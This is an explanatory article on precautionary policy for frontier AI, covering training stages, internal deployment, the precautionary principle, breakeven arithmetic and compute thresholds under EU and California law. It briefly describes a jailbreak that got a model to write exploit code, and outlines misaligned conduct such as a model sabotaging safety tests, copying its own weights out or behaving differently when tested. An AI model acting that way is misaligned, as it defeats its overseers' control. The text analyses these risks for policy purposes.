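# Precautionary policy for frontier AI: thresholds, misuse testing, incident reporting and compute monitoring

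## How frontier models are built and released, and where policy can intervene

Precautionary policy for frontier AI is the set of rules and practices that governments and companies apply to the most capable AI models before anyone knows for certain how dangerous those models are. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, decide in advance which results would require them to add protections or wait, and report accidents and misuse after release. Governments also try to track the computing power used for training. Some of this is law, and much of it is voluntary commitments by companies. Each measure applies at a particular stage of a model's life, and its usefulness depends a good deal on what the developer can still undo at that stage.

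A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about biology and planning a journey. The highest level keeps rising, and definitions differ on how close to it a model must be. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices issued before the first international AI summit, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. The choice of definition matters most for models that anyone can download. The best of these trail the leading models by about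 a year or somewhat less, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. The wider definition therefore includes the best downloadable models, while the UK definition excludes most of them.

Frontier models in December 2026 are far more capable than those of a year earlier. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. The strongest models now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In June, Anthropic, a leading American developer, released a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled experts.

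### From pretraining to internal use

A model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine its output for any input. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations attempt it.

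At this stage a developer can still postpone the run, halt it or delete the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a postponement of six weeks or more, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the discussion site LessWrong. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how far the model acts as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

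Security matters before release because a thief can copy an unreleased model. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely possessing some models may be dangerous if the developer cannot protect the weights. It suggested that developers test smaller or earlier models before starting a large training run, then test the new model at preset checkpoints.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines in post-training. The developer may have people rate the model's answers and reward the kind they prefer, or reward solutions in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining, and the developer can repeat it if the result is unsatisfactory. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in ability came increasingly from post-training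 and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which makes the size of the pretraining run a poorer guide to what a model can do.

The company then starts to use the model itself, before or without releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment. How long it lasts varies, and outsiders often cannot find out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects the known cases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. For GPT-5, the only public figure is that METR, an independent evaluator, had access for three weeks before release. Delaney and colleagues infer that the internal period has been getting shorter, but they acknowledge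 that OpenAI may have been testing GPT-5 for more than three weeks, so the evidence for this trend is weak.

An internal model may have access to the company's training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the weights of other models. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Outsiders see almost none of this. Public scrutiny of a released product exposes problems, and the company often makes improvements in response. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use generates no such feedback. This lack of outside scrutiny matters more as developers hand more of their own research to their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes specific information for developers to include in their reports to the public and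 to regulators.

A company can switch off an internal model at any time, but some of the model's effects would remain. A model that helps to train its successor could corrupt the training data or the tests, and Delaney and colleagues note that such damage may compound from one generation to the next and be difficult to detect.

### Release, and what a developer can take back

Developers can release a model in many ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among them, each suited to a different level of risk. In a limited release, the developer chooses the users. A general release opens the model to the public, usually as a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer owns or rents. Users send it requests through an app or through an API, which lets other software connect to the model.

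Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model under two names on 9 June 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in its launch announcement.

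Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government issued the order because of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online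 after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic thought the recall was unjustified. It said that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. An outsider can hardly judge who was right, because this is the company's own account and, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic switched off the hosted model, repaired its safeguards and restored it within nineteen days, but it could not take back anything that users had already obtained.

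A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Most such models, though often called "open source", are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and code private. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which stops casual users, but copies on private computers remain. New safeguards work only if users choose to install them. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, Anthropic could have trained the same classifier but could not have made anyone use it. Users can also remove the original safeguards with a little further training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering dangerous material out of the training data resisted such tampering ten times better than defences added afterwards. But the developer must decide to filter before pretraining,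 when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

Open weights let researchers without large budgets study a leading model and find its flaws, let speakers of neglected languages adapt it, and let a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. Because some deployments are easier to reverse than others, the UK government's rule of thumb is to deploy a model on a small scale, or in ways the developer can reverse, before doing anything large or irreversible.

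Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, except that nobody would have decided the model was safe to publish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Misuse and misaligned action

A model can contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or through misaligned action. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model helps, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In misaligned action, the harm comes from the model's own conduct, when it uses its abilities in ways that neither its developer nor its user wants, such as sabotaging a safety test or copying its own weights to an outside server. Delaney and colleagues do not count ordinary failures as misaligned action, for example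 when a model writes faulty code because the task is too hard for it.

Misuse and misaligned action call for different protections. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is useful against a criminal but does little when an agent takes a harmful step during an innocent job. The two risks also arise at different stages. Most misuse becomes possible when outsiders gain access to a model, so limiting access limits the risk. Misaligned action can begin without outside access, on the first day of internal deployment. The most awkward exception to this pattern is an employee who misuses an internal model, possibly a helpful-only version, before any release. Rules that start at the point of sale would not cover this. Protecting the model's weights helps with both risks, because it guards against a human thief and a model that tries to copy itself out.

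For both dangers, Delaney and colleagues propose that companies ask whether the person or the model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Arguments that a model lacks the means are the most likely to fail over time, since each generation is more capable than the last. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity rely on access controls and monitoring, which testers must keep attacking to know that they work. They expect motive to matter most in the long run. A government can assume that some people have the motive, but a model's motive depends on its training and is hard to measure, because a model may behave well in a test and differently elsewhere.

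Both dangers also concern public policy because developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models might do, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and so have limited reason to spend on preventing the rest.

### Who acts, and at which stage

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models and make most of the decisions described so far. Two government institutes test models and their safeguards: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards during the suspension. Independent evaluators such as METR examine models by agreement with the developer. This dependence is a weakness because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work,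 as Brundage and colleagues warn. Regulators such as the European Union's AI Office receive the reports that laws and codes of practice require. Chip makers and cloud companies supply the hardware for pretraining, so they can notice a very large run before the model exists.

The table sets the main policy measures against the stages at which they act.

| Measure | Stage at which it acts | What it can achieve there |
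|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies) | Before and during pretraining | Brings a model or its developer under a rule before anyone can test the finished model |
| Capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance) | From the first test results, and again before each widening of access | Obliges the developer to add safeguards, delay or stop |
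| Capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) | Checkpoints in training, before internal use and release, and at intervals afterwards | Informs the decision to go on; after publication of the weights it can only warn |
| Safeguard | Data filtering before pretraining; refusal training in post-training; weight security from the first checkpoint; classifiers and access limits while the model is hosted | Lowers the risk from a given ability; users can remove most safeguards once they have the weights |
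| Government review | Chiefly between post-training and general release; for Fable 5, also three days after release | Can delay or restrict a release, or suspend a hosted model |
| Incident report | From internal deployment onwards | Prompts repair or withdrawal of a hosted model, and informs later decisions about others |
| Compute monitoring | Before and during pretraining | Reveals large training runs, including those a developer has not announced |

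## What the precautionary principle says, and which version applies to AI

Developers that filter dangerous material out of training data and governments that set compute thresholds both act before anyone has seen what the finished model can do. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the 1970s, and governments later applied it to chemicals, fisheries and the climate, where proof of harm might come only after the damage. People now use the name for demands ranging from a modest duty not to wait for proof to a complete ban, so saying that the principle applies to AI means little without specifying which version.

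### Three versions and what they ask of a developer

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This is the weak version of the principle, because it rules out uncertainty as a reason not to act but still allows other objections, including cost.

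Suppose a developer is about to release a model that gave ambiguous results when testers asked it about dangerous viruses. Under the weak version, the developer cannot refuse to add a filter merely because nobody has proved that the model would help a terrorist, but it can refuse if the filter costs too much for what it achieves. Once it has taken the affordable precautions, it may release the model.

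A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and campaigners who met in Wisconsin in January 1998 went further. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) covers any threat to health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The developer in the example would have to hold its model back until it had evidence that the model gives no real help with viruses, or that its safeguards work. The ambiguous test result, which left the developer free to release the model under the Rio wording, would now count against release. How much the statement demands depends on the standard of proof, which it doesn't specify. No developer can prove a general-purpose model harmless in every use, so requiring such proof would in practice be a ban. Requiring a fixed set of tests would be closer to the licensing of medicines.

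The third version forbids any activity with a possible catastrophic outcome. Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes an example from a European conference on marine protection, in which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. Good test results would not help the developer, because no test removes all doubt. The ban might well cover internal use and training too, since staff could misuse an unreleased model. Richard Stewart, an American law professor, describes a slightly milder form, which lifts the ban if the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

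European Union policy draws on all three. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) starts from a position close to Rio's, in that it lets officials act when they have identified a possible harm, evaluated the science as fully as they can, and found that it does not settle the size of the risk. European law already puts the burden of proof on producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives by treating these products as dangerous until the company shows otherwise. The Commission allows officials to do the same for other products case by case but refuses to make this a general rule. It considers a total ban excessive for some risks and the only possible response to others.

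### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one when companies demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they will accept any rule. In 2003 he argued against the strong version, under which a government must regulate any scientifically plausible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objected that it gives no direction, not that it is too cautious. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both, along with every step in between.

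Delaying a model can also cause harm. If a developer holds back a model that is good at finding flaws in software, hospitals and power companies keep running programs with flaws the model would have found, and criminals may find them first. The delay also gives time to competitors whose safeguards may be worse. If a developer must show that releasing a model will do no serious harm, then to be consistent it should also have to show that waiting will do none, and it probably can't show either.

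People still find the strong version helpful because, Sunstein argues, they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and they worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. Governments are selective too. Europe took more precautions than the United States against hormones in beef but fewer against mad cow disease.

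Sachs (2011) defended the strong version against the charge of vagueness, using the example of the Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law on industrial chemicals. Medicines licensing partly supports this defence, because a statute can name the act that needs permission and the party that must supply the evidence, so the regulator knows what to do. But waiting still carries risks. Some patients die while a good drug awaits approval, and a legislature that creates a licensing system has, explicitly or not, accepted some of those deaths.

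The European Commission avoids paralysis by requiring officials to compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, in the short and the long term. The measure they choose must be proportionate to the level of protection that society wants, and it must not aim at zero risk. They must treat comparable cases alike and stay consistent with earlier decisions. A precaution lasts only while the evidence is inadequate and the risk too high for society to accept, so officials must review it as the science develops. They can make the producer responsible for the missing research. Sunstein found most of this sensible but objected to the Commission's giving health precedence over economic considerations, because a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense.

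These tests would usually favour restricting a model's release temporarily and publishing a list of the results that would end the restriction. The rule about comparable cases also matters. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it complained about the suspension of Fable 5 on the grounds that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Commission leaves politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

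### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed keeping a strong precautionary principle but applying it only in suitable cases. Sunstein (2024) examines this proposal in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One rule for such situations is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to choose B. If they learned that A brought the bullet once in ten million times and that B nearly always brought the slap, they might prefer A.

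Gardiner took the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. With these limits the principle no longer forbids every course, because it does not apply where the precaution is itself ruinous, but it also applies to far fewer cases. Sunstein notes that it may even become trivial, since people need no philosophical argument for avoiding a catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing to do so. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single principle captures people's intuitions about precaution and instead offers a handful of practices from navigation. Even so, Steigleder, Keyserlingk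 and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that more and more authors defend a precautionary principle for catastrophes in particular.

AI meets some of the conditions better than others. For the most extreme risks, it is easy to accept that there are no reliable probabilities. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI does horrific harm within fifty years, and there is no record of past cases to count. Surveys only collect opinions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But Sunstein thinks that regulators can usually place a probability within some range, and for misuse a developer can narrow that range by testing its model.

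The case for a ban fails on the condition that people care little about the gains they give up. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate, in Sunstein's words, "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and a patient whose disease AI might help cure cares a lot about those gains. Gardiner would probably reply that "little" is relative. He thought climate change met the condition because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable compared with the possible damage. Sunstein disagrees even about climate change. But the condition concerns only what a particular precaution gives up. A two-month delay postpones most of a model's benefits and destroys some of them, chiefly for people who die in the meantime, so it comes much closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban does.

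Human extinction, or a pandemic that kills millions, is hardly acceptable. But maximin compares the worst outcomes of each option, so it favors caution only if the cautious option's worst outcome is less bad. If a careful developer waits while a careless one releases a similar model, the catastrophe may happen anyway. A government that can bind every developer in its territory therefore has a stronger maximin argument for caution than a single company does, though foreign developers weaken that argument.

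Critics mostly attack the claim that the threat is realistic. During the debate on a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, described the dangers as nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Under the Commission's standard, that objection would not be enough to dismiss the dangers, because officials must consider even a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible, and many leading AI researchers believe the dangers are realistic. It is harder to say where the line between realistic and unrealistic falls. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement of its probability.

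Together, these conditions support limited delays and release requirements much better than a ban. Sunstein has come to a similar view. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but found it attractive under four conditions. By 2024, he thought strong protective measures were reasonable when a catastrophe's probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He gave AI as an example and accepted that society might end up taking too many precautions.

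### Those who apply the principle to AI and those who refuse it

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They say the precautionary principle has spread from environmental protection to public health and dangerous technology, and has become a general principle of international law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has linked it to the duty of due diligence, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also base this duty on states' obligation to protect the right to life. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that "The proof, we fear, will kill us", to argue against waiting for proof.

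The first step is the doubtful one. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. They also cite a legal scholar who limits the principle to the environment. Even if the duty exists, it requires only some regulatory action, which a government could take without banning anything.

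Druzin and colleagues name several critics who reject the principle for AI, including Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington, and the legal scholar John McGinnis. According to Druzin and colleagues, these critics object that precautionary regulation would slow technical progress and reduce what people gain from AI.

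In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed an opposing rule, the proactionary principle. It places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an innovation and requires them to count the benefits lost. Under this rule, the developer with the ambiguous virus results could release its model unless a critic showed that a restriction would do more good than harm. His main argument is that people learn about a technology by using it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. He also argues that the regulator's excessive caution after a patient died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999 set the whole field back by years. His case is persuasive for mistakes that people can survive and correct, such as the jailbreak of Fable 5, but much less so for a flaw in a model whose weights are already public.

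The disagreement reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of precaution therefore risk controlling the wrong thing, while More's approach risks acting too late. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours hosted models over published weights and temporary rules over permanent ones. This advice helps less with a model that could do irreversible harm within days of its release.

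### A decision under unknown probability

An invented case shows how the versions differ. A developer can release a model now or spend two months testing and repairing it first. Experts agree that, if the developer releases it now, the probability that the model causes $1 trillion of harm is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, but they can say nothing more about it. The two months of work would cost $2 billion, including the benefits users lose by waiting, and would halve that probability.

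The expected saving from testing is half the probability multiplied by $1 trillion. It equals the $2 billion cost when the probability is 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

| Probability of the harm | Expected harm if released now | Expected harm avoided by testing | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $5 million | −$1.995 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | −$1.5 billion |
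| 1 in 250 | $4 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $5 billion | +$3 billion |

Sunstein recommends this kind of calculation, called breakeven analysis, when regulators know the range of benefits but not the probabilities within it. In one of his examples, a rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so its benefits exceed its cost even at the low end. In the calculation above, the cost falls inside the range of benefits, so the decision depends on where in that range the true benefit lies, which nobody knows.

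Sunstein considers it arbitrary to fill the gap by assuming equal likelihoods, because this can be done in two ways that lead to opposite decisions, and the evidence favours neither. If all the probabilities in the range are equally likely, the average is about 0.5% and testing is worthwhile. If each power of ten is equally likely, so that a figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 is as probable as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average is about 0.14% and testing is not worthwhile.

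Under the weak version, the developer cannot use the lack of proof of danger as a reason to skip the tests. But it only has to take cost-effective measures, and it is not yet known whether testing is cost-effective. The weak version therefore allows a government to require the tests but does not oblige it to.

If the developer must show safety and the regulator sets the limit at 0.4%, the developer has to delay release because it cannot rule out a probability of 1%. It may have to wait even after the two months, since half of 1% is still above the limit. Under More's principle, a critic would have to show that the probability exceeds 0.4%. The critic cannot, so the developer releases now.

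The prohibition blocks the model both before and after testing. Even at the highest probability, banning the tested model avoids an expected $5 billion of harm, so on expected value the ban is worthwhile only if the model's benefits to society would be less than $5 billion.

Read literally, maximin has the odd result of ranking testing below immediate release. Testing makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't exclude it, so the worst outcome with testing is a loss of $1 trillion plus the $2 billion already spent. The rule also ranks never releasing above both options unless the model's benefits are worth $1 trillion or more. Economists often use an amended rule that assumes the highest probability of catastrophe in the range instead of the worst outcome. At 1%, testing reduces the expected loss from $10 billion to $7 billion, including the cost of testing, so the amended rule recommends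 it.

All these calculations treat a loss of $1 trillion as exactly 500 times as bad as a loss of $2 billion. Many people would give the larger loss more weight than that. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends such risk-avoidance as a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If society gave the catastrophe twice the weight, testing would be worth its cost from 0.2% upwards. Society would have to give it 400 times the weight for testing to be worth its cost across the whole range.

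The Commission's approach would add a cheaper step, paying for research into the probability before committing to the full two months. Knowing the probability exactly would be worth about $400 million if all values in the range are equally likely, and about $170 million if every power of ten in the range is equally likely. A preliminary study costing a small fraction of either sum could be worthwhile if it showed whether the model's probability is probably above or below 0.4%.

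## How thresholds are set: training compute, capability and risk

The 0.4% limit in the last example is a risk threshold, the probability of a given harm above which a regulator would object. Enforcing such a threshold requires a reliable estimate of a particular model's risk, which nobody can yet produce. Legislators have therefore relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while developers have relied mainly on dangerous capabilities.

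*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and capability as a rough guide to the harm it may cause. A developer knows the compute before training starts, but it learns a model's capabilities only by testing, and it can only estimate risk. The paper therefore recommends using a compute threshold first, to pick out models for closer examination, and a capability threshold to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Risk thresholds would help determine how strict the capability thresholds should be.

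### The compute lines in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, compares California's law with the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted.

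President Biden's 2023 executive order also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to notify the federal government before developing a model above that threshold, describe how they protected its weights and share the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European and Californian compute thresholds have different legal effects. In Europe, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, suggests danger. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the act's duties for frontier models do not apply to a model below it, however capable that model is.

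A developer can calculate roughly where a model will fall before training begins. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. With 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the sum is:

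6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model's training compute is nine times the European threshold and 10% below the Californian one. SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards good answers, so a further 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training would put the model over the Californian threshold.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

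Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the ability of the model above becomes much cheaper to reproduce:

| When a developer trains the model | Compute needed for the same ability | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
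| Now | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| One year later | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Two years later | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

At this rate, the tenfold difference between the two lines equals only about fifteen months of progress. But the sixfold figure is an average over many tests, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly.

Over time, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold gain abilities that used to require far more, while better chips lead to more models that exceed the threshold but are nowhere near the frontier. A legislator worried about one particular ability should therefore keep lowering the threshold, and one who wants to regulate only the leading companies should keep raising it. Because the right adjustment depends on the threshold's purpose, it is useful to state that purpose before choosing a threshold, as *The California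 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises. The report, which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urges policymakers to prepare to replace the measure as well as the number.

The second problem caused a public argument in October 2026, when a safety bill drafted by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Rough arithmetic supports him. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But legislators could meet this objection without changing the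 threshold by adding a revenue test. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models

The first problem, capable models below the compute threshold, was further advanced than most outsiders had thought. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities.

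*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on LessWrong, relays a clarification from social media that the figure includes post-training. Anthropic was therefore counting compute in much the same way as SB 53 does. Under the act's definition, most of the company's 2026 models are not frontier models, so Anthropic could release them in California without the transparency report that the act requires for each new frontier model. The company publishes long reports on these models voluntarily.

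Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, not all of them, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the strongest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would still need to publish a safety framework, but the framework would have to cover only its frontier models. In Europe, a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations is well over the threshold, while one that used a tenth of that is below it and would come under the heavier duties only if the Commission designated it.

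Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the compute count even less certain. SB 53 counts the compute used to train a model and to modify it later, but it does not clearly count the compute used to train a separate, larger model whose answers served as training data. A developer could therefore train one very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell smaller models that get much of their ability from it but fall below the threshold.

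The opening post of the LessWrong thread called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a group with fewer chips might escape notice and still train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would reduce this about threefold, so an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶. Nesov is an outsider, and he had just lowered his estimate for some other Claude models because of Kaplan's statement. Regulators without the developer's records also have to guess.

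### What could replace or supplement compute

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower loss means a better model. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A loss limit has one important advantage over a compute limit, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss and brings the developer closer to the limit. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with equal losses could differ greatly in how well they break into computers. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system would also need other measures.

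A capability index would include the effects of reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines scores from many tests into one number. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's ECI scores for its own models directly with the public scores, because Anthropic calculated them partly from internal tests. A law based on an index would need to specify the tests and who runs them, and allow for sudden jumps in scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than a model Anthropic had released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A regulator using the old trend to predict when a model would cross a threshold would have been four months late. An index also averages over many abilities, so a model that is mediocre at most things but very good at virology could stay below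 the threshold.

Better algorithms are less likely to make a spending threshold obsolete than a training-compute threshold, and spending includes the cost of experiments as well as the final training run. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, but the company now spends that much in about ten days. Some of the money pays for answering customers' requests, so a spending threshold partly measures popularity. It would also miss a small company with an unusually good method.

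The California report mentions the number of users as another possible measure. This makes sense for harms that grow with use, but a model still in internal deployment has no outside users.

A law can apply its threshold to the developer rather than to each model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine whole companies, because risk also depends on a company's hardware, security and management, and because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. A company over the threshold would have the same duties for its smaller, efficient models as for its largest. But a new company with no revenue and no earlier models could train something dangerous before it met any test of size, so a developer threshold still needs a compute or capability threshold beside it.

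*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California must still make as it puts SB 53 into practice. In November 2026, an official review recommended baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopts that wording, the compute threshold will matter less in California, but many small companies will come under rules that legislators wrote for a few large ones.

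### Where judgement enters a capability threshold

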